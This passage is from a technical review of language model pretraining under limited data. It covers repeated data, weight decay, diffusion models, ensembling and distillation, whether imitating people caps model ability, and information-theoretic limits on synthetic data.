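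The damage was greatest between these extremes. For the largest model, the worst case was about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times. Chudnovsky and colleagues attribute this peak to a trade-off between memorising the copies and learning patterns that apply elsewhere. They found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so the effect does not seem to be limited to language models.

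Across all the models, the worst repetition raised the loss by only 1% to 4%, but loss falls so slowly with compute that even a small increase cancels the benefit of a lot of compute. The largest model did no better than a run without duplicates that used 67% of the compute. The copies took up only 10% of the training, so deleting them would apparently have given a better model with less compute. The 67% figure is approximate because it comes from a curve fitted to just six runs.

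Deliberately repeating a small, valuable dataset can work well when a developer has plenty of other text to mix with it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models on such mixtures, for example a little German text with unlimited English. If a run of 10 billion tokens is 20% German and there are only 100 million unique German tokens, the model trains on each one 20 times.

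The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20, far more than the four that do little harm when a developer repeats everything. Sedova and colleagues explain that the fresh English text limits overfitting. Larger models overfitted the German text sooner but still reached a lower loss on it. This is consistent with the harm from accidental copies, because Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the scarce kind of text, while Chudnovsky and colleagues measured it on the whole dataset.

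Repeating the best documents sometimes worked less well than using a wider selection. In another experiment, Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents by quality. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 when the scarce set was the top 1% of documents and 2.33 when it was a larger set from the top 10%. The larger set was slightly lower in quality but needed much less repetition.

Mixing helps with German or mathematics because there is more human text of other kinds to add. It does not help in this way when a developer has already used all the available human text.

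### Coupling model size and data

The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. Each combination was tuned for the best number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values). Larger models gained more from extra text, presumably because small ones lacked the capacity to use it.

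Their alternative, called SoftQ, puts both quantities inside one bracket:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the loss switches from being limited by model size to being limited by data. Xu and colleagues fitted each law to the results for up to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the losses at 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for the effective-data formula. SoftQ does not include the number of epochs, so it predicts the best loss a developer can reach but not how long to train.

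For an infinitely large model, SoftQ reduces to E plus a term proportional to 1/U^(α/(1+α)). The exponent has the same form as in Hutter's model of rare facts. Its fitted value was 0.125, so halving the loss above E would take 256 times as much text. The fitted E was only 0.306 nats, which is implausibly low for web text. The experiment used at most 400 million tokens, so it provides little evidence about where the curve levels off.

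Xu and colleagues also tried to help the model learn more from each pass over the data. Their method, masked-input regularisation, trains the model on the original text and on a copy with some tokens hidden at random. The model has to predict the next token in both, so it cannot rely on memorising the exact words that came before.

The idea comes from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens and had seemed better suited to scarce data than ordinary models. With 257 million parameters and a standard weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. Much stronger weight decay lowered the losses to 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from poorly chosen settings. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the final difference does not show which type is better.

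Hiding tokens still helped ordinary models that already had strong weight decay. With 100 million unique tokens, it lowered the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 200 million to 400 million tokens, the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, though the second copy takes extra compute. It also raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%, which is only five points above guessing.

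### The finite-data limit after repetition

Repetition lowers the finite-data limit, and by a large amount when the dataset is small. The table below compares two losses for C4. One is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model after a single pass, using the constants that Lovelace and colleagues refitted. The other is the lowest loss that Muennighoff and colleagues reached with any combination of model size and epochs.

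| Unique tokens | Predicted limit with one pass (nats) | Lowest loss reached with repetition (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 6.2 | 3.72 |
| 400 million | 4.4 | 3.26 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 2.86 |

Much of the gain probably comes from longer training. A single pass over 100 million tokens allows few parameter updates, and the data term in the Chinchilla law includes the extra loss from stopping so soon. More epochs reduce that extra loss, but they do not add facts or phrases that the text lacks.

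The benefit of repetition shrinks as the dataset grows, from about 2.5 nats at 100 million tokens to about 0.6 at 1.5 billion. For 1 trillion tokens, the effective-data formula predicts that unlimited repetition would lower the limit by only 0.05 nats, from about 1.96 to 1.90.

The penalty law cannot give a better estimate for very large models, because its penalty grows in proportion to model size, which implies that even one repeat would ruin an infinitely large model. In practice, a developer can choose a smaller model or reduce overfitting during training. Strong weight decay, for example, cut the penalty constant by about 70%. The lowest loss achievable by repeating data therefore depends on the rest of the training recipe as well as on the text.

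## Can better training get more out of a fixed dataset?

Most of the training runs used to measure the limits so far had settings suited to plentiful text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go when the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text.

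### Stronger weight decay

The first experiments used the standard recipe, which tunes the learning rate and the number of epochs but leaves weight decay at its usual value of 0.1. The best loss was 3.75, from a model with 600 million parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse.

Weight decay shrinks every parameter at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. For the largest model, at its peak learning rate of 0.001, the usual weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.01% per step. An epoch takes about 800 steps, so a parameter that training doesn't otherwise update loses about 8% of its value per epoch. With a weight decay of 3.2, it loses more than 90%. The model sees a pattern shared by many documents repeatedly during an epoch, which keeps restoring the parameters that encode it. It sees a quirk of one document only once per epoch, so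 the quirk tends to fade.

Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, separately for each model size. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. Larger models then always did better, and the losses followed a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

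Doubling the model's size roughly halves the gap between its loss and 3.43, the estimated finite-data limit for this recipe. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within about 0.04 of that limit, so the estimate does not extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Tuning each model separately mattered, because the loss no longer fell steadily with size when every model used the weight decay that was best for the smallest one.

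### Do diffusion models learn more from the same text?

Weight decay is also relevant to the claim that diffusion models make better use of scarce text. These models predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. A passage of L tokens can be masked in 2^L ways, so a model rarely trains on the same masked version twice. An ordinary model predicts the same next tokens from the same preceding text in every epoch.

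Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models. On 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models reached their lowest loss, 3.71, after 50 epochs. The diffusion models started far behind but reached 3.55 after 500 epochs, with no sign of overfitting. They need a lot of compute to overtake autoregressive models, and in the fitted law, doubling the dataset multiplies that amount by about 4.5.

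The advantage also appeared in larger experiments. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding benchmarks.

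The main objection is that both comparisons left weight decay at 0.1, which is much too low for an ordinary model trained on the same data so many times. When Xu and colleagues used stronger weight decay, the gap closed at all three model sizes they tested.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a similar conclusion from benchmark scores. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. One variant kept next-token prediction but hid random input tokens, as diffusion does. Another used dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero during training.

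| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Hiding tokens gave almost the whole benefit of diffusion, and two older methods of preventing memorisation gave more.

Other attempts to improve ordinary models with noise were less successful. Ni and colleagues found that noise helped but did not close the gap with diffusion models. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that neither hiding tokens nor dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, improved the loss. They came close to diffusion by training an ordinary model on the same text in 16 different token orders. The kind of dropout may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues also saw little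 benefit from dropout in the attention layers, and their 51.3% came from dropout in the layers that process each token separately.

Most of the reported advantage therefore seems to come from weak settings for the ordinary models, but this is uncertain because none of the comparisons with stronger settings was as large as the 10-billion-token Python run. Loss may also be the wrong measure. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that perplexity can be misleading for comparing different families of model. At 1.7 billion parameters, another kind of diffusion model beat ordinary models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, despite worse perplexity.

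### Averaging several models

If compute is unlimited, a developer can also train several models on the same text and combine their predictions, forming an ensemble. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the models differed only in their random starting parameters and in the order of the training text. The ensemble takes the geometric mean of the models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1.

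Suppose there are three possible next tokens and A is correct:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ensemble, after rescaling | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Each model has a loss of 0.69 on this token, but the ensemble has a loss of 0.59. The general rule is:

ensemble loss = average loss of the members + ln Z

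Z, the sum of the geometric means before rescaling, is 0.90 here. It equals 1 when the members agree exactly and is smaller when they disagree, so ln Z is zero or negative. The ensemble's loss is therefore never higher than the average loss of its members. The ensemble gains most when its members make different mistakes, but it doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

Models trained on little text disagree a lot. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li about data in which any one of several features is usually enough for a correct answer. In this theory, a single model tends to learn just one of the features, while separately trained models learn different ones. Separate training seems to be essential, since ten models trained jointly in an early experiment beat a single model by only 0.02 nats. Averaging the models' parameters instead of their predictions gave benchmark scores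 close to chance.

The gap between the ensemble's loss and its limit shrank roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of models in the ensemble, so two models give about half of the possible gain and five give about 80%. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each was enough to get below a loss of 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

The ensemble did better with members that were worse individually. Training each 300-million-parameter member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay made it overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's loss limit from 3.34 to 3.27. The estimated limit falls to 3.17 if both the number and the size of the members grow without bound.

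To express these gains as data efficiency, Kim and colleagues calculated how much more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss:

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss (nats) | Data efficiency at that loss | Data efficiency of the best model actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75, measured | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43, extrapolated | 2.29 | 2.09 |
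| Tuned weight decay and ensembling | 3.17, extrapolated | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The last column is safer because it involves no infinitely large models or ensembles. Its best ensemble averaged 64.4% on three question-answering benchmarks, compared with 60.7% for a single 1.4-billion-parameter model with tuned weight decay. The ensemble combined five models of that size.

Kim and colleagues reported a larger gain in data efficiency, 17.5-fold, in a test on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models, each starting from an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6%. One model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. However, the single model used a larger batch, so it processed more text between parameter updates. Reducing the batch size alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so the comparison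 does not isolate the benefit of ensembling.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model of the same size, but distillation can avoid this. Kim and colleagues sampled text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, without any prompts, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

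The new model learned partly from unchecked synthetic text, and it beat the estimated 3.43 limit for single models trained on the human text alone. It did not beat the 3.17 limit for ensembles trained on the same human text. Through the synthetic text, the new model learned what other models had already extracted from the 200 million tokens.

A single model can even improve on a teacher of its own size, a procedure called self-distillation. The teacher in this experiment had 300 million parameters and a loss of 3.71. Kim and colleagues trained two students of the same size on 6.7 billion tokens each, counting repeats:

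| Model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 3.71 |
| Student trained on generated text only | 4.07 |
| Student trained on equal amounts of real and generated text | 3.44 |

A student trained only on the teacher's output can at best copy the teacher, and it falls short when that output is a finite sample. A student that also trains on the real text starts from different random parameters than the teacher. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, it combines the features it learns from the text with those the teacher learned, like an ensemble of two models.

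Comparing the student with its teacher exaggerates the benefit, because the teacher was trained with the settings for ensemble members and therefore overfitted. The student's loss was 0.13 nats lower than that of the best ordinary model of the same size, which is still a substantial improvement without additional human text.

### Choosing settings for larger runs

These results depended on an exhaustive search for the best settings at each model size, which nobody can afford for a very large run. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, instead predicted the settings from smaller runs. They searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and number of epochs, and found:

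best weight decay ∝ parameters^0.40 × epochs^0.66 / unique tokens^0.87

The best weight decay thus increases by a factor of about 1.6 when the number of epochs doubles, and falls to a little over half its value when the amount of text doubles.

They also added ensembling to the overfitting law of Lovelace and colleagues. With fixed settings and a single model, following that law for 100 million tokens gave a lowest loss of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ operations, and more compute then raised the loss. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much. The largest of these runs used 12 times the compute of the runs used for the fit. Better settings without ensembling only delayed the rise in loss.

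Ensembling pays off only when compute is very plentiful compared with text. Baron and colleagues estimate that a second model becomes worthwhile above this budget:

compute ≈ 14,000 × (unique tokens)^1.9

For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. For 15 trillion tokens, it would be about 1.5 × 10²⁹, roughly 4,000 times as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. The formula comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so the second figure is only a rough estimate.

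A public contest, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), has produced a larger claimed gain. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute, and the lowest validation loss wins. In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. The contest and Kim and colleagues use different baselines, so the two multipliers are not directly comparable. Choosing winners by their loss on the same validation text probably also makes the leading entries look slightly better than they are.

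### Does the gain last on larger datasets?

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. For each recipe, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each of the four dataset sizes:

L = E + A/D^α

D is the number of unique tokens. The exponent α was between 0.23 and 0.24 for all three recipes, and E was between 1.89 and 1.96. The recipes differed mainly in A. If E and α are exactly the same for two recipes, the better one is worth a constant multiple of the data:

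data efficiency = (A of the standard recipe / A of the better recipe)^(1/α)

A better recipe then lowers the finite-data limit at every dataset size but doesn't remove it. The best recipe's data efficiency of 5.17 corresponds to an A about a third smaller than the standard recipe's, so its loss above E is also about a third smaller. Halving that loss would require a data efficiency of about 19.

How far this pattern extends is uncertain. Repeating the fit with different random seeds moved the single-model limit at 200 million tokens by at most 0.02. The ensemble limits are less certain, because each is extrapolated over model size from values that were already extrapolated over the number of members. The curve over dataset size then fits three constants to only four such limits. Kim and colleagues advise treating the limits as rough estimates.

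The law that Xu and colleagues proposed fitted the runs of Kim and colleagues better than a Chinchilla-type law did, with a typical error of 0.008 nats instead of 0.040. Extrapolations depend heavily on the choice of formula, however. The single-model curves from the two studies both fall by about 0.23 nats between 200 million and 400 million tokens, but when they are extended to 15 trillion tokens, one ends up about 1.4 nats below its value at 200 million and the other about 2.1.

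The constant multiplier is just as hard to confirm at that scale. If the standard recipe and the best one shared the same E, their fitted curves would be only about 0.04 nats apart, but their fitted values of E differ by up to 0.07. The experiments are therefore good evidence for a severalfold gain at around a billion tokens, but they are not enough to tell whether the gain would be larger, smaller or absent at 15 trillion.

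## Does imitating people limit a model to human ability?

More text and better training recipes bring a model's predictions closer to what people write. The imitation argument is that even a model that predicted people perfectly would be no more capable than they are.

### The argument for a limit

In a given context, let p(y) be the share of people who would write token y next, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

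expected loss = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

= −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The first sum is the entropy of p, which corresponds to the irreducible loss and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, because ln x is never more than x − 1, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ(q − p), which is zero. The divergence is zero only when q = p. With unlimited data and a large enough model, the loss is therefore lowest when the model copies human behaviour exactly.

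Suppose that in one chess position, club players choose move A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that B is the best move.

| Model | A | B | C | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the players | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Usually plays the best move | 5% | 90% | 5% | 2.13 |

The stronger player has more than twice the loss, and further training on club games would make it weaker.

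Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, derived a limit on performance from the same reasoning. They assumed that k people contribute equally to the data and all face the same situations. A perfect imitator then gives each answer as often as the group does, so its expected score is the group's average:

imitator's score = (1/k) × Σ (score of person i) ≤ score of the best person

Under these assumptions, the imitator can't beat the best person, and it falls short unless everyone is equally good.

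### The case from reinforcement learning

Some of the best-known researchers who argue that imitation limits a model to human ability work on reinforcement learning. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to copy it. In their experiment, a network trained on human games predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it.

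Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extended the claim from games to AI in general. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently, but argue that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie beyond what people currently understand, so existing human data cannot contain them.

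Silver and Sutton see a similar limit when people score a model's answers. If an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the model cannot learn that a plan the expert dislikes would have worked better. They want scores to come from measured results instead, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material.

Silver and Sutton also use a historical example. A model that learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas. They argue that without similar interaction with the world, a model becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

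They don't expect a fixed procedure for generating synthetic data to solve the problem, because an improving model would soon outgrow it. Sutton has since gone further, and he and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Sutton and Silver now have a commercial interest in the alternative to imitating people. Sutton founded Oak Lab with Javed to build agents that learn from their own experience. Silver cofounded Ineffable Intelligence, a company valued at $5 billion. It plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

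### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The proof that q should equal p is correct, but p describes what appears in text, which can include things its writers could not have predicted. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a web page on which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A person can write "8633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model has to factor 8633 to predict the "89" that follows it, which is harder. A model that matched the page's statistics perfectly would therefore need an ability that the writer never used.

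Less artificial text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example, credited to Yudkowsky and Soares, of doctors writing case histories of a disease they don't understand. The doctors only have to record each symptom as it appears. A model that reliably predicted the next symptom would have to learn how the disease develops, and could learn more about it than the doctors know.

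Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, demonstrated the effect on a small scale. Their program generated sequences of eight symbols from a random table, which gave the probability of each symbol after each of the others. The model received the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to estimate the missing probabilities from earlier symbols in the sequence. It learned to do this, and its loss matched the lowest that this strategy allows. The program that generated the data had the full table and did not estimate any probabilities.

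In another experiment, however, the model had to predict the output of a simple rule without seeing part of the input. The compute needed to reach the lowest possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Reaching a lower loss may therefore require an ability that would take too much compute to learn.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post made a similar distinction. They agreed that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but objected that this does not determine how good any particular model becomes. One commenter also questioned his claim that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human", because people too face tasks that a more intelligent person would do better.

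Language models passed people at next-token prediction years ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people had lower accuracy and higher perplexity on web text than even GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, both small for the time. Yet these models were far from superhuman at most useful tasks. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models' advantage in prediction may come from storing more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good predictor may still plan badly.

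Even if a model understood far more than the people it imitates, its answers would normally be no better than theirs. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a person well enough to predict their mistakes and repeats those mistakes on stage, so she performs only as well as the person would. To get better answers from such a model, users have to select outputs by some criterion other than how closely they imitate people.

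### Outplaying the players in the data

One simple way to depart from pure imitation is to lower the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks its less likely options. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues showed that a low temperature works like a majority vote among the people in the data.

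Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise make a favourite blunder:

| | Best move | Blunder B | Blunder C | Blunder D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 3 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make a variety of blunders, a model that imitates them perfectly will also find the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, the model will almost always choose the best move, because each blunder is less common than the best move.

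Now suppose that all three players favour blunder B. Their average is 40% for the best move and 60% for B, so the low-temperature model always blunders and does worse than any of the players. In a mix of both kinds of position, lowering the temperature helps only when fewer than 60% of positions involve the shared blunder.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of game records, without giving them board positions or the rules. Each model's training data included only games between players below a certain rating. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

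With the temperature near 0, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. The first model was therefore almost 500 points above the best players in its training data, a gap at which the higher-rated side would normally be expected to score more than 90%. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that limit, and at temperature 1 none of the models exceeded theirs.

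The advantage came mainly from a small number of positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits the idea that weaker players often lose because of occasional serious blunders, which a vote can remove.

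Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data was less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a stronger player who makes random mistakes, while players rated 1500 probably have more weaknesses in common. The moves in the third dataset did vary less in common positions, but this measure excludes most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. The network may also have been too small to play much above 1500, whatever its data.

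Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Zhang and colleagues stress that the gain comes from removing errors, and that they saw no evidence of solutions a human expert could not have found.

### Combining what different people know

A model can also benefit when its sources know different things. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 20% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. Each averages 55% across the two subjects. If each wrote half of the text on both subjects, a perfect imitator would also score 55%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, it would do better:

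0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

This works even at temperature 1 because the two people no longer contribute equally to every topic, whereas the earlier proof assumed they did. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They proved that, with two writers, it can succeed only if each tends to write more of the text than the other on the topics where they are more accurate.

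They tested this and two other ways for a model to surpass its sources, using thousands of invented facts and simulated experts who wrote about them. In the test of skill denoising, the voting effect from the chess experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1. It did well at temperature 0 because about 20 experts agreed on the truth about a typical fact, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

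To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert either 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy improved as the experts kept more closely to their own topics.

Skill generalization is the most ambitious, because no expert can answer the question. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another might know where that author was born, but neither can name the birthplace of the book's author. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters could recall nearly all the separate facts, but it answered only 34% of such combined questions correctly, while simple statistical shortcuts scored 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its score rose to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into skill selection, because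 some expert had already stated the fact needed at each step.

*REALM* (2026) drops the earlier assumption that all sources deserve equal weight, and estimates each annotator's expertise without using known correct answers. It models each label as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess, with more weight on the best answer for more expert annotators. Because it treats errors as random, the method offers no obvious protection when most annotators share a misconception.

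*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tested whether a model can do more than blend similar examples. One task used a rule that gives 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so the examples closest to an unseen case always have the opposite answer. Blending them gives 0% accuracy, but small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned the rule. In some training runs, they instead learned a different rule that also fitted the examples. These were tiny networks on artificial tasks, so the results show that such learning is possible, but not how often it happens in large language models.

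### Which human sets the limit?

"Human level" can refer to an average person, the best individual, or everyone's pooled knowledge. A model is limited to the average only if it samples at temperature 1 and the people it imitates all face the same situations. Lowering the temperature or learning from specialists is often enough to exceed the average.

A model can also surpass the best individual it imitates. The chess models beat every player in their data, but only when the players' errors were varied enough to cancel out. Surpassing each specialist in a large group is easier when the comparison covers all of the group's subjects, because no one person can match the whole group across them.

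Pooled knowledge is a much higher standard. If it means the best answer that anyone in the data could give to each question, voting and skill selection can approach it but not exceed it. Models did exceed it on questions that required combining two experts' facts, but the facts were already in the data. A model that predicts records of the world could go further, as in the example of the unfamiliar disease, but only if the records contain the relevant evidence.

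A model that learns only from human records is therefore still limited by the evidence they contain. It has no basis for correcting an error that everyone shares if nothing in the records conflicts with it. Silver and Sutton's example of Newton's mechanics illustrates this limit. By 1859, astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. A very capable model trained on text from that period might have inferred that the theory was incomplete. Text from 1725 contained no such measurement, and a model could not have obtained one by predicting that text better.

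Mathematics differs from physics in that a model can find new theorems without new observations. Many theorems that nobody has yet proved already follow from axioms in existing textbooks, but the model still has to work out the proofs.

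## Can generated data teach a model anything new?

Suppose a developer trains a model on a fixed collection of human text, has it write ten times as much text, and trains a second model on the result. The new text is computed entirely from the old text. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, seems to rule out any benefit.

### The data processing inequality

The mutual information I(X; D) is the average amount by which learning D reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 50% chance that the last train has left, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit (0.69 nats). A passer-by who is right 90% of the time tells her whether it has left. This reduces her uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the answer contains 0.53 bits of information about the train. If someone else relays the answer and reverses it 10% of the time, the relayed answer is right 82% of the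 time and contains only 0.32 bits. Relaying it perfectly would preserve the 0.53 bits, but retelling it could not add information about the train unless one of the people retelling it had also looked at the platform.

For a language model, let X be the facts about the world, D the corpus, and Z anything produced from D alone, such as a synthetic dataset or a model trained on one. The production of Z may include random choices. The inequality is:

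I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. D and Z together contain the same information about X whichever of them comes first:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The bar means "given", so I(X; Z | D) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has D. This is zero, because Z depends on the world only through D. Therefore I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z). The subtracted term is never negative, so Z can't contain more information about X than D does.

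In *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) proved a similar result in statistics: data generated from an estimate adds nothing to the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a sample can determine an unknown quantity. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times and gets seven heads. Her estimate of the chance of heads is 70%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If she then has a program generate 1,000 more tosses with a 70% chance of heads and treats all 1,010 as real, the calculated standard error shrinks to 1.4 points, but her estimate is no more precise than before.

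The inequality has two important conditions. It applies only when the generated data comes from D alone, and it compares Z with everything that D implies, not with what a particular model has learned from D. This leaves three possible sources of gain:

- The generator may have learned from other data.
- A measurement or a verifier may supply information from outside the corpus.
- Computation may bring out something that the corpus implies but the model has missed.

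The self-distillation experiment described earlier is an example of a gain from computation, because the student model outperformed its teacher using the same 200 million tokens.

### What the generator learned elsewhere

Synthetic data can improve an estimate when it adds information that the original data lacks. Suppose an assistant records a series of coin tosses but leaves out every second head, and the record shows six heads and six tails. An analyst who knows about the mistake can add six artificial heads, which raises the estimated chance of heads from a half to two-thirds. Dale and colleagues describe a similar case. In the same way, a model trained on medical textbooks can add correct explanations to a small set of case notes.

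Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, derived a bound for the later stages of training, when developers adapt a pretrained model to particular tasks. It limits the expected gap between the model's error on the real task and its error on the synthetic training data. In simplified notation:

gap ≤ C × [distance(task, generator) + distance(generator, synthetic data)] + c × √((R − ΔI)/n)

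C is the largest possible loss, c depends on the network and the loss function, and n is the number of synthetic examples. The distances measure how much the probabilities of different outputs differ. ΔI is the information gain, the part of the generator's output that the prompt does not account for, and R collects the remaining terms. More information from the generator lowers the bound, as long as its output stays close to the real task.

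ΔI counts both knowledge and random errors, since both make the output less predictable from the prompt, so the distance terms have to penalise the errors. Reducing the upper bound on the error also does not guarantee a lower error. Gan and Liu tested the theory only on artificial clusters of points. The real sample covered some of the task's clusters, while the generator covered all of them and some irrelevant ones. Synthetic data helped more when the generator covered more of the clusters missing from the real sample, and less when it added more irrelevant ones.

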